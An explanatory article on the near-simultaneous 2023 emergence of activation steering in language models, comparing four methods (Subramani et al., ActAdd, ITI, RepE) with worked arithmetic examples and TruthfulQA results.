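# The Near-Simultaneous Discovery of Activation Steering in 2023

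## What it means to steer a model through its activations

Activation steering controls what a language model writes by changing numbers inside the model while it runs. A language model such as GPT-2 turns text into long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it predicts the next word. A user steers the model by adding another list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations at a chosen point. This pushes the output towards some property, such as a warmer tone or a truthful answer. When the user stops adding the vector, the model behaves as it did before.

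The method took its present form in four works. Subramani, Suresh and Peters's *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* appeared in May 2022. The other three appeared within about six months in 2023: Turner, Thiergart and colleagues' *Activation Addition* (a blog post in May and a paper in August), Li, Patel and colleagues' *Inference-Time Intervention* (June), and Zou, Phan and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (October). Did the groups make the same discovery independently, and why did the method spread so fast afterwards?

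Terminology varies. Turner and colleagues call the technique activation engineering, and Li and colleagues call it activation editing. *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a vgel.me blog post about the October paper, calls the steering vector a control vector.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

GPT-2 and most of its successors are transformers, neural networks that take in text and predict what comes next. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "wedding" whole when a space comes before it but cuts "Weddings" into three tokens. For the models discussed here, the tokenizer also puts a special marker token in front of the text.

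The network looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2-XL, which Turner and colleagues used for most of their experiments, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2-XL). Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward module, which works on each position separately.

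Neither module replaces the vector that it receives. Each one adds its result to it. If x_l is the vector at one token position when layer l begins, then

x_{l+1} = x_l + (outputs of the attention heads) + (output of the feed-forward module).

The vector at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no computing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. Each token position has its own stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

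The attention module has several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. A head first computes a "value" vector from the stream at every position. For each position, it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors there and at earlier positions, so information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones. It converts that average back into the format of the stream to produce its output. In "I love dogs", a head might give "love" a large weight when computing its output for "dogs", which carries information about the verb into the stream at the noun.

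After the last layer, the network takes the vector at the final position and turns it into one score, z_v, for every token v in its vocabulary. A function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u).

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. A program picks the most likely token or draws one at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. One run from input tokens to distribution is called a forward pass.

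### Weights and activations

A forward pass uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of the matrices that the layers compute with, and GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion of them. Their values are set during training, when the network repeatedly predicts the next token of a real text, a backward pass computes how each weight contributed to the error, and the weights are adjusted slightly. After training, the weights stay fixed and are the same for every input.

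Activations are the numbers that the network computes from a particular input. "I love dogs" makes four tokens with the marker in front, so its residual streams hold 4 × 1,600 = 6,400 numbers at any one layer. Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, consists only of forward passes, which leave the weights unchanged and compute new activations for each input.

This distinction is what separates steering from most earlier ways of controlling a model.

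### Other ways to control a model

Suppose a developer wants politer answers. Prompting changes the input text by putting an instruction or a few sample answers before the user's question. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on polite examples. Some versions adjust every weight, while others adjust or add only a small set. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also changes the weights, but it trains the model using scores from a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences. Weight editing directly changes selected weights, for instance to alter one stored fact. Guided decoding changes the scores or probabilities used to choose the next token, so that polite words appear more often. Activation steering changes the activations the model computes between the input and those scores, and leaves the prompt and weights alone.

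In May 2022, Subramani and colleagues sorted earlier work on controlling models into three families: trainable decoding, prompt design and fine-tuning. In August 2023, Turner and colleagues listed four, with activations as a separate family alongside weights, decoding and prompts.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, picture the weights as a landscape and a forward pass as a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Steering is therefore easy to undo. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that users store many vectors and apply or remove each one as needed, which nobody can easily do with a fine-tuned model. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering as precise, efficient and reversible, but with weaker guarantees about behaviour overall. They call these ratings indicative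 and base them on earlier papers, not new experiments. They also warn that a vector for one property can disturb others, since a model's representations of different concepts overlap.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that activation steering often does worse than prompting, and proposes a new steering method to close the gap. Prompts do have weaknesses. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B for polite, neutral or impolite text, and a second model classified only 56.7% of the outputs as the requested type. The figure rose to 77.2% when they instead added a fixed bonus to the scores of words typical of the target class, which is guided decoding rather than activation steering. But they used a version of Llama without instruction training, and prompting is weakest on such models.

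### The basic operation

At its simplest, steering is a single addition:

h' = h + c·v, at layer l.

Here h is the residual-stream vector at some token position just before the chosen layer l, and h' is the vector that layer l receives instead. The steering vector v has as many entries as h, and its direction represents the property that the user wants more of. The coefficient c is a single number that scales v, so doubling c doubles the addition and a negative c subtracts the vector. The forward pass then continues as usual, and every later layer computes with the altered vector.

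The four works differ mainly in whether they obtain v by optimisation, by subtracting one set of activations from another, or with the help of a trained classifier. The other two quantities, the coefficient c and the layer, are settings. Turner and colleagues try a range of values for both and usually settle on a c between 3 and 15 in absolute value. They report that middle layers work best, although in their test on wedding talk the effect peaked as early as layer 6 of 48. Too large a coefficient can ruin the output, and they say they do not understand when this will happen.

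The formula also doesn't specify which token positions receive the vector. Users can add it at a few prompt positions or at every generated token. They can also add it to the outputs of individual attention heads, as Li and colleagues did. These outputs feed into the residual stream, so the shift ends up there too.

### A worked example with one number per token

A toy case from May 2023, when activation addition first appeared, shows the arithmetic. It shrinks every residual stream from 1,600 numbers to one.

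Suppose a user wants a model to talk about weddings when given the prompt "I love dogs". Just before layer 6, the streams for "I", "love" and "dogs" hold the numbers 20, 35 and 5, and a fourth stream belongs to the marker at the front. The user then runs the model on a second text, the single word " wedding". The marker and the word are one token each, so there are two streams, which hold −10 and 36 just before layer 6. The user saves this pair as the steering vector, v = (−10, 36).

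The model runs on "I love dogs" again, and when it reaches layer 6, the user adds the saved numbers to the first two streams, with c = 1. The marker's number drops by 10, and the number for "I" rises from 20 to 20 + 36 = 56. The numbers for "love" and "dogs" remain 35 and 5. Layer 6 and everything after it then run normally.

The model predicts the next token from the stream for "dogs", which the addition did not directly change. The prediction still shifts because, from layer 6 onwards, the attention heads use the streams for the marker and for "I" when they compute what to add to the stream for "dogs". Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a change near the start of a prompt can affect everything the model writes after it.

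In the same example, if c = 2, the user adds −20 and 72, and the number for "I" becomes 92. If c = 1 but the vector is added one position further to the right, "I" becomes 10 and "love" becomes 71. In GPT-2-XL, each of these numbers is a list of 1,600 numbers, so the wedding vector has 3,200 entries, which are added one by one in the same way.

Ordinary prompting fits the formula too. Starting with streams that are all zeros and adding a prompt's initial token vectors before the first layer, with c = 1, gives exactly a normal run on that prompt. Turner and colleagues therefore argue that activation addition generalises prompting, since c can take any value while a token is either in the prompt or absent from it. Heyman and Vandeputte also treat prompting as a form of activation steering, but they find that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others,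 a pattern that popular steering methods do not reproduce.

Turner and colleagues remark that in most programs, adding values to loosely chosen places in memory would produce nonsense. A transformer can still produce sensible text after such an addition partly because every layer already receives a sum, so a steering vector reaches it in the same form as the output of an earlier layer. This does not explain why a particular direction would represent a concept such as weddings. For that, researchers rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, so that pushing activations along a direction produces more of the concept. Ostermann and colleagues need only a weaker version, in which the structure is roughly linear in enough places for steering to work.

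Turner and colleagues in turn count successful steering as evidence for the hypothesis. They consider it stronger evidence than the results of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. A probe may pick up a pattern that doesn't affect what the model does next. If adding the "love" direction makes the model write more lovingly, the direction has at least some causal influence on the text.

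## How the four methods work

### Extracting a vector by gradient descent (May 2022)

Subramani and colleagues tested whether a trained language model already contains the information it needs to write a given sentence. If it does, adding one suitable vector to its activations should make it write that sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, twelve layers and 768 numbers in each residual-stream vector.

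For each target sentence x, they look for the vector z that makes the sentence most probable:

ẑ = argmax_z Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, z).

Here x_t is the sentence's t-th token, and p is the probability that the model gives this token when it has the earlier tokens as input and z added to its activations. The sum is largest when the model finds every token of the sentence likely. The search has four steps:

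1. Fill z with random numbers.
2. Run the model on the target sentence with z added at a chosen place, and compute a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct tokens low probabilities.
3. Run a backward pass to find how each entry of z affects the loss, and change z slightly so that the loss falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The search uses gradient descent, the same procedure used to train networks, but adjusts only the 768 entries of z. To check the result, the researchers give the model only a beginning-of-sentence marker and z, and take the most probable token at every step. If the search has worked, the model outputs the target sentence.

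Subramani and colleagues took 64 sentences of 5 to 128 words from each of four sources (film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia). They scored the output with BLEU-4, which compares two texts by the runs of one to four words that they share and reaches 100 when the texts match. When they added z after the attention module of layer 6, the score was 100 if they added it at every token and 99.8 if they added it only at the first. Layer 7 gave almost the same result. Scores were much lower at the ends of the network, with 34.0 when they added z to the initial token vectors and 6.7 when they added it just before the model computes its next-token scores. They suspect that the initial vectors hold only low-level information, and that too little of the network remains after the last layer to make use of z.

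Near-perfect recovery is less surprising than it sounds, because the vector has room to store the whole sentence. Its 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes at two bytes each, while the researchers estimate that a 128-word sentence takes about 896 bytes as plain text. The vector could therefore be just a coded copy of the sentence. To test this, they extracted vectors for the book sentences with their tokens shuffled and for strings of random tokens. Recovery was best for the real sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for the random strings, so the vector relies on what the model has learnt about English. But a text compressor built on a language model would show the same ordering, so the controls rule out rote storage but don't show that a direction in the model stands for a meaning.

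For 63 of 64 book sentences, eight searches for a vector, each from a different random starting point, all recovered the sentence. The average of the eight vectors still scored 99.4, so the vectors for one sentence lie close together. The space between sentences is less regular. When the researchers drew 24 new vectors at random, with the same means and variances as 4,000 extracted ones, only five produced full sentences.

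Their style-transfer experiment is closer to what people now use steering for. They extracted vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

z_offset = mean(z_target) − mean(z_source).

To change the sentiment of a new sentence, they extracted its own vector and added a multiple of the offset:

ẑ = z_sentence + λ · z_offset.

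The model then generated a sentence from ẑ. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 and became "the desserts were very tasty" at λ = 1.5. Steering from positive to negative was less smooth. "The taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at λ = 1.5 and changed to "the taste is unpleasant" only at λ = 2.

The researchers used a classifier trained on Yelp reviews to check whether the sentiment had flipped, and BLEU to measure how much of the original sentence remained. For λ from 0.25 to 10, the method did about as well as a 2017 system that learns its own sentence space from labelled data, and it stayed competitive with only ten labelled sentences per class. Methods borrowed from unsupervised machine translation did much better, although they used the full training set and a different test set. At high values of λ the model often repeated words.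 The method also requires a separate search for every sentence that a user wants to change.

### Activation addition (May 2023)

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, the later title of their activation addition paper, removed the search by gradient descent. Their method, ActAdd, computes the steering vector from two ordinary forward passes:

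1. Write a contrast pair, which is a prompt p₊ with the desired property and a prompt p₋ with the opposite property or none. Examples are "Love" and "Hate", or "weddings" and a blank space.
2. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on each prompt and save the residual-stream vectors just before layer l. Call them h₊ and h₋.
4. Subtract one set from the other, position by position: h_A = h₊ − h₋.
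5. Run the model on the user's prompt. At layer l, add c · h_A to the residual streams, beginning with the first token, and let the rest of the forward pass run.

Turner and colleagues call c the injection coefficient.

The toy example with one number per token left out the subtraction. Its saved numbers were −10 for the marker and 36 for the word " wedding". Suppose that replacing the word with a blank space gives −10 and 30. Subtracting these from the first pair gives the steering vector (0, 6). The marker's entry is zero because the marker comes first in both prompts, and later tokens can't affect it. The 6 is the difference between " wedding" and a blank, since the subtraction removes whatever the two have in common.

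Turner and colleagues made several of the choices by trial and error. For a neutral p₋, repeated spaces worked best and the end-of-text token worked notably badly. Adding the vector further along the prompt steered more strongly, but changing the last stream reliably broke the syntax, perhaps because the model could no longer blend the addition into its attention computations. They chose c and l by grid search, trying combinations from a list, usually with c between 3 and 20 and l between 6 and 24. Good settings often carried over from one contrast pair to another when the properties were about equally abstract.

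In their clearest test, they steered GPT-2-XL toward weddings, using the difference between "weddings" and a blank space as the vector, with c = 1. They added the vector before one layer at a time and measured how often the completions contained wedding-related words such as "bride" or "marriage". The intervention already worked at the first layer, grew stronger up to layer 6 and then weakened. At layer 6, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% for the unsteered model.

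This is a large effect, and the sweep over layers shows that it doesn't depend on one particular choice of layer. But counting words is a crude measure, since a completion that mentions a bride in broken English still counts. A topic is also easier to detect than a trait such as honesty. Turner and colleagues report that they tried various contrast pairs until they found ones that worked, although most took only minutes to find. Their results therefore show that good vectors are easy to find by hand, but not how often a user's first guess will work.

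### TruthfulQA

The main results for both of the later 2023 methods are on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote it to measure what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

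They designed the set to make GPT-3 answer wrongly. They first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights, and removed those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers and a source.

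An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" or "I don't know" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also judge whether each answer is informative. People made these judgements in the original study. Because human evaluation is expensive, they also trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to label answers true or false. It agreed with the human labels 90–96% of the time on models whose answers it had not seen in training.

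The best model Lin and colleagues tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions and both truthful and informative on 21%. A person with internet access who answered a sample of 250 questions scored 94% and 87%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Lin and colleagues think this is because larger models learn to imitate their training text better, including its misconceptions, though they add that some questions may exploit other weaknesses.

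The benchmark also has a multiple-choice form, in which the researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each reference answer instead of having it write one. In the strictest scoring, known as MC1, a question counts as correct only if the true answer has the highest probability.

Lin and colleagues meant TruthfulQA for zero-shot use only, with none of its questions in the prompt or in training. They suspected that a model shown some of the questions beforehand would look more truthful than it is on real tasks.

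### Inference-time intervention (June 2023)

Li and colleagues began with a gap between what a classifier can find in a model's activations and what the model writes. Inference-time intervention, or ITI, is their attempt to close it. They developed it on LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion weights, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Split TruthfulQA into single question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. This gives 5,918 pairs.
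2. Run the model on each pair and save the output of every attention head at the last token, before the model converts it to the format of the residual stream.
3. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true pairs from false ones. The probe computes p(true) = sigmoid(θ · x), where x is the head's output, θ is a list of weights that training adjusts, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Four-fifths of the pairs serve for training, and the remaining fifth for measuring accuracy.
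4. Rank the heads by accuracy and keep the best K.
5. For each of these heads, find a "truthful" direction and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
6. While the model writes its answer, shift the output of each chosen head by α standard deviations in the truthful direction, at every token.

Leaving out the feed-forward module, the altered layer is

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_h ( Att_h(P_h x_l) + α σ_h θ_h ).

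The matrix P_h projects the residual stream down to the head's smaller dimension, Att_h is the head's attention step, and Q_h projects the result back up. The steering vector is α σ_h θ_h, where θ_h is now whichever direction step 5 produced. It is zero for every head outside the best K. Scaling by σ_h makes each head's shift proportional to the usual spread of its activations, so one value of α can work for all heads.

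Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but a minority did well. The best, on head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. Because the heads differed so much, Li and colleagues shifted only the best ones, which made 42.3% of answers both truthful and informative, compared with 35.4% when they shifted every head. After trying a range of values, they settled on K = 48 heads and a shift strength of α = 15. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so the method changes fewer than one in twenty, but it pushes each of those far outside its normal range.

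*Inference-Time Intervention* reports a gap of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and generation accuracy in LLaMA-7B, and takes it as a sign that the model often "knows" a true answer that it does not give. Some of this gap exists because the probe has an easier task. It only has to label an answer it is given, and labeling every answer false would be right about 56% of the time, since TruthfulQA has on average 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question. When generating, the model has to produce a true answer itself.

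The best-known result concerns Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues found the heads and directions on one half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Alpaca's score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. In their abstract, they call this figure truthfulness, but it is the truthful score multiplied by the informative score, which keeps a model from scoring well by declining to answer. The truthful score alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%.

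Multiple-choice results improved much less. Alpaca's rose from 27.8% to 31.9%, so nearly all of the improvement was in freely written answers, which GPT-judge had scored. Li and colleagues compared GPT-judge with human ratings for LLaMA-7B, with and without ITI. GPT-judge slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness, but they saw no sign that it favoured the steered model.

ITI made models more truthful but somewhat less helpful. As α grows, the model answers "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score first rises and then falls. On Vicuna, another instruction-tuned LLaMA, ITI raised truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the share of truthful answers gives an informativeness of about 93% before the intervention and 84% after it. Li and colleagues leave the choice of α to the user,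 since a cautious user may want a higher value than one who wants full answers.

They also compared several ways to choose the direction in step 5, with LLaMA-7B and the best α for each:

| Direction | α | Truthful and informative (%) | Truthful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 |
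| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 |

Contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method, finds a direction without labels by training a classifier to give logically consistent judgments on a true and a false answer to the same question. The probe-weight direction is the list θ that the probe learnt in step 3. The difference of means is the head's average output over the true pairs minus its average output over the false pairs. This direction clearly performed best, and Li and colleagues used it in their other experiments. A probe learns the direction that best separates the two groups, which need not be the direction from one group's average to the other's, so a good classifier can make a poor steering vector. The random direction had almost no effect, so the gain does not come from merely disturbing the heads.

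When each method could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, ITI did worse than putting sample questions and answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt. ITI gave a combined score of 43.5%, the sample questions and answers gave 49.5%, and the two together gave 51.4%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 36.1%. All of these methods draw on TruthfulQA itself, and Lin and colleagues warned that using it this way would make a model look better than it is.

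Li and colleagues partly addressed that worry by applying the directions and settings from TruthfulQA unchanged to three other question sets in multiple-choice form. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects). These gains are modest, but they make it unlikely that the directions capture only the quirks of TruthfulQA.

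### Representation engineering (October 2023)

Zou and colleagues proposed a wider programme called representation engineering (RepE), which covers reading and control. Reading means finding a direction in the activations that tracks a concept such as truthfulness, and control means changing the activations, or the weights that produce them, to alter behaviour. Their basic reading method is linear artificial tomography (LAT), which they liken to a brain scan. It has three steps.

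**Designing the stimulus and task.** To find a concept, such as truthfulness, the researchers put many short texts into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in the text and stops where the model would state the amount. To find a "function", meaning something the model does, such as being honest, they use a pair of prompts with the same content, one instructing the model to be honest and the other to be dishonest.

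For a concept, Representation Engineering saves the residual-stream vector at the last token of each filled-in template. For a function such as honesty, it saves a vector at every token of the response, because the model has to be honest or dishonest throughout.

To fit a linear model, Zou and colleagues pair up the saved vectors, subtract within each pair, and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, which they call the reading vector, v. The dot product of v with the activations for a new text is that text's score for the concept.

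When looking for a function, "Representation Engineering" flips the sign of every other difference before running PCA. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs, so if all the differences ran from "dishonest" to "honest", that subtraction would remove the direction the method is meant to find.

Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough. Most of the procedure needs no labels, but PCA does not determine which end of v means "true" or which layer to use, so a few labelled examples are used to choose both.

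For control, there are three things a user can apply:

- The reading vector itself, which is the same for every input.
- A contrast vector, which the user computes afresh for each input. The model runs on the input under two opposing prompts, and the difference between the activations becomes the steering vector. If the user steers several layers, they recompute the difference layer by layer from the bottom up, because a change in an early layer alters the later ones.
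- Low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA, which trains a small set of extra weights so that the model's activations move to where a steering vector would have put them. Since it changes the weights, it is a form of fine-tuning that takes its target from steering.

The vectors can then enter the computation in three ways. With R as the current activations and R' as the new ones:

- Linear combination: R' = R ± v, which strengthens or weakens the concept.
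- Piece-wise operation: R' = R + sign(Rᵀv) v, which pushes the activations further towards whichever side they are already on.
- Projection: R' = R − (Rᵀv / ‖v‖²) v, which removes the component along v altogether.

Users can scale v by a coefficient in each case. The linear combination is the basic steering operation, h' = h + c·v.

The main TruthfulQA test used two chat models, LLaMA-2-Chat with 7 and 13 billion weights, and the MC1 score. The opposing prompts were "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". To avoid the problem of training on the test, Zou and colleagues computed the reading vectors and trained LoRRA on Alpaca's instruction data, which has nothing to do with TruthfulQA. Their results, in percent correct:

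| Model | No control | ActAdd variant | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 47.9 | 42.3 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 47.5 |

In their introduction, Zou and colleagues report a gain of 18.1 percentage points over zero-shot accuracy. This is the larger model's rise from 35.9% to 54.0% with the contrast vector, which needs extra passes through the model for every input. The fixed reading vector, which is closest to what most people mean by steering, gained 6.5 points on that model and 3.1 on the smaller one. They also report that telling the models to be more truthful did not raise the standard score, so the gain is not just the effect of the prompts that produced the vector.

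They also tested reading alone on the same questions, leaving the model unchanged and choosing answers by LAT score instead of by the model's own probabilities. Average accuracy across the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-weight models rose from 32.3% to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which of three sets of texts they had used to find v. They compared this with a method that does not use activations, in which they asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words. That method averaged 47.2%, though for the 13-billion-weight model it slightly beat LAT with one of the sets of texts (50.3% against 49.6%).

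Zou and colleagues conclude from the difference between the LAT score and the standard score that the models are often dishonest, meaning that they give answers at odds with an internal concept of truth. This conclusion is open to question. The standard score measures which answer the model assigns the highest probability as text, and a popular misconception may be probable because people repeat it, as Lin and colleagues argued about imitative falsehoods. Calling this dishonesty assumes that giving a text high probability amounts to asserting it. The steering result doesn't depend on that assumption, since it shows only that moving the activations changes the model's choice.

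### Which results have been retested

ActAdd has had the most follow-up. Turner and colleagues repeated the wedding experiments on GPT-J, which has six billion weights, and saw the same pattern. Their broader set of vectors mostly worked on LLaMA-13B too, but three failed: the anger vector, the harm vector, and one meant to make the model place things in Rome instead of Paris. In a later revision of the paper, they tested newer models on a harder task, continuing 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. An automatic toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3-8B. OPT's text also became noticeably less fluent, as its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

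Of the other groups, only Zou and colleagues tested ActAdd. Their variant takes the difference between the two prompts at the last token only, which they say did better than the original implementation. In their table, it raised the TruthfulQA scores by 2.7 and 2.9 points. This independent test suggests that the method has an effect on a task it was not designed for, but it does not replicate the wedding result.

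Like Li and colleagues, Zou and colleagues found that the best classifier is not the best steering vector, though they used a different model and concept. They extracted directions for utility, meaning how pleasant or desirable a situation is, from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and compared several linear models. Logistic regression, the kind of probe Li and colleagues trained on each head, classified scenarios most accurately, but adding its direction hardly changed what LLaMA wrote. The difference between the two classes' means did best overall across their tests.

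The four works include no such check of the other headline figures. None of the three 2023 papers reran the sentence-recovery or Yelp experiments of Subramani and colleagues, although Turner and colleagues confirmed with their own method that the middle layers are the best place to intervene. Zou and colleagues did not include ITI in their TruthfulQA comparison. Turner and colleagues did not rerun the RepE paper's contrast-vector experiment in their revision, which came out after that paper. They note there that the two papers steer different models on different tasks.

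## Whether the four methods are one discovery

The statement that activation steering works can mean at least three things, and the four works do not support them equally:

- The addition claim: adding a vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes in a chosen way.
- The extraction claim: a user can compute that vector directly from example texts, without searching for it by gradient descent.
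- The direction claim: models represent concepts as directions in activation space, so the vector stands for the concept itself.

A person can accept one of these claims and doubt another. The sentence vectors of Subramani and colleagues control the output almost perfectly, but each may do little more than encode one sentence. This result supports the addition claim but doesn't settle the direction claim.

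In May 2023, Turner and colleagues wrote that they were not the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its residual streams, but were the first to do so without machine optimisation. They therefore sought priority only for the extraction claim. The other two claims have older roots. Li and colleagues trace perturbing activations to text-control methods from 2019, which needed repeated forward and backward passes. Zou and colleagues trace the idea of meaningful directions to research on word vectors from 2013, which found that adding and subtracting these vectors captured relations between the words' meanings.

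| Work | Addition | Extraction without a search | Concepts as directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues, May 2022 | Yes | No | Weak support, from one sentiment offset |
| ActAdd, May 2023 | Yes | Yes, from two forward passes | Support for topics and moods |
| ITI, June 2023 | Yes | Mostly: averages give the direction, but trained probes choose the heads | Support for truthfulness |
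| RepE, October 2023 | Yes | Yes for reading and contrast vectors, no for LoRRA | Support for many concepts, from reading and control |

On this division, all four works make the addition claim, and the three from 2023 also make the extraction claim. The case for a single discovery in 2023 therefore depends on extraction, and it holds only if the three methods do the same thing to the model and find roughly the same vectors.

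### ITI as one vector per layer

ITI looks like the exception because it shifts attention heads, while ActAdd and RepE change the residual stream. But its formula reduces to the basic steering operation. Multiplying a sum by the matrix Q_h gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so the shifts separate from the heads' normal outputs:

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_h Att_h(P_h x_l) + α Σ_h σ_h Q_h θ_h.

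Everything before the last term is the ordinary layer. The last term doesn't contain x_l, so it is the same for every input and every token. If v_l = Σ_h σ_h Q_h θ_h, the intervention adds α·v_l to the residual stream, which is h' = h + c·v with c = α. Li and colleagues point out in the first version of their paper that ITI adds one constant vector per layer, however many heads it shifts.

Suppose a layer has two chosen heads that each output one number, and the residual stream has two numbers. One unit of output from head 1 adds (1, 2) to the stream, and one unit from head 2 adds (0, 1). The truthful direction is +1 for head 1 and −1 for head 2, each head's output has a standard deviation of 0.1, and α is 15. The intervention then adds 15 × [0.1 × (1, 2) − 0.1 × (0, 1)] = (1.5, 1.5) to the stream, whatever text the model is processing.

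ITI still differs from ActAdd in adding its vectors between the attention and feed-forward modules, at many layers at once and at every token the model generates. Its vectors are also more constrained. In LLaMA-7B, each head can write only to a 128-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional stream, and ITI shifts 48 heads across the model's 32 layers, an average of one and a half per layer. ITI is therefore a restricted form of adding vectors to the residual stream, which can reproduce anything ITI does as well as shifts that a few heads cannot produce.

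### Three pairs worked by hand

The methods also need to agree on which vector to add. An example with two numbers per activation shows when they do. Suppose a user has three contrast pairs:

| Pair | With the property | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| B | (4, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| C | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |

ActAdd uses one pair, so with pair A its steering vector is (2, 1). The difference of means, which worked best for Li and colleagues, is the average of the three differences, (2, 0.67). Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues published in December 2023, uses the same average.

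PCA on the differences finds the unit vector u that maximises the sum of (u · d)² over the three differences d. That vector is about (0.99, 0.12), which is again close to the average. But most PCA software first subtracts the average from its inputs, a step called centring. After centring, the differences become (0, 0.33), (1, −1.67) and (−1, 1.33). This removes what the three had in common, and the remainders run from upper left to lower right, so the principal component is now about (0.54, −0.84).

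A linear probe finds another direction. Gradient descent from zero weights on these balanced groups first moves the probe exactly along the average difference. Further training turns it towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups, which here is (0.71, 0.71).

| Extraction rule | Direction, scaled to length 1 | Angle from the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | (0.95, 0.32) | 0° |
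| Pair A alone | (0.89, 0.45) | 8° |
| PCA on the differences, not centred | (0.99, 0.12) | 11° |
| Linear probe, fully trained | (0.71, 0.71) | 27° |
| PCA on the differences, centred | (0.54, −0.84) | 75° |

So whether RepE belongs with the others could depend on whether the differences are centred before PCA. In the appendix on their procedure, Zou and colleagues subtract within each pair, normalise each difference and then fit the PCA, without mentioning centring. But for functions such as honesty they alternate the signs of the differences, which guards against the effect of centring. In the example, flipping B gives (2, 1), (−3, 1) and (1, 2). Centred PCA on these returns about (1.00, 0.07), which is 14° from the average of the original differences. For concepts such as truthfulness, they usually pair texts at random, so about as many differences point one way as the other and their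 average is near zero even before centring.

The *EasySteer* toolkit (2025) offers two versions of PCA that handle centring differently. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, leaving half the difference and its negative. These average to zero, so centring changes nothing and the example gives (0.99, 0.12). The other applies PCA directly to the differences, which gives (0.54, −0.84) if the PCA routine centres them. A later step corrects the sign but can't fix a direction that is 75° off.

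### What the subtraction removes

Most of these rules subtract one set of activations from another, and there is a common reason why that helps. Activations in language models do not scatter evenly around zero. They share a large offset in one direction, whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation as

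x = a·f + b + n,

where f is the direction of the wanted behaviour, a is its strength in this text, b is the shared offset and n is everything else. The average over many texts that show the behaviour comes close to a·f + b, and b can swamp the part that matters.

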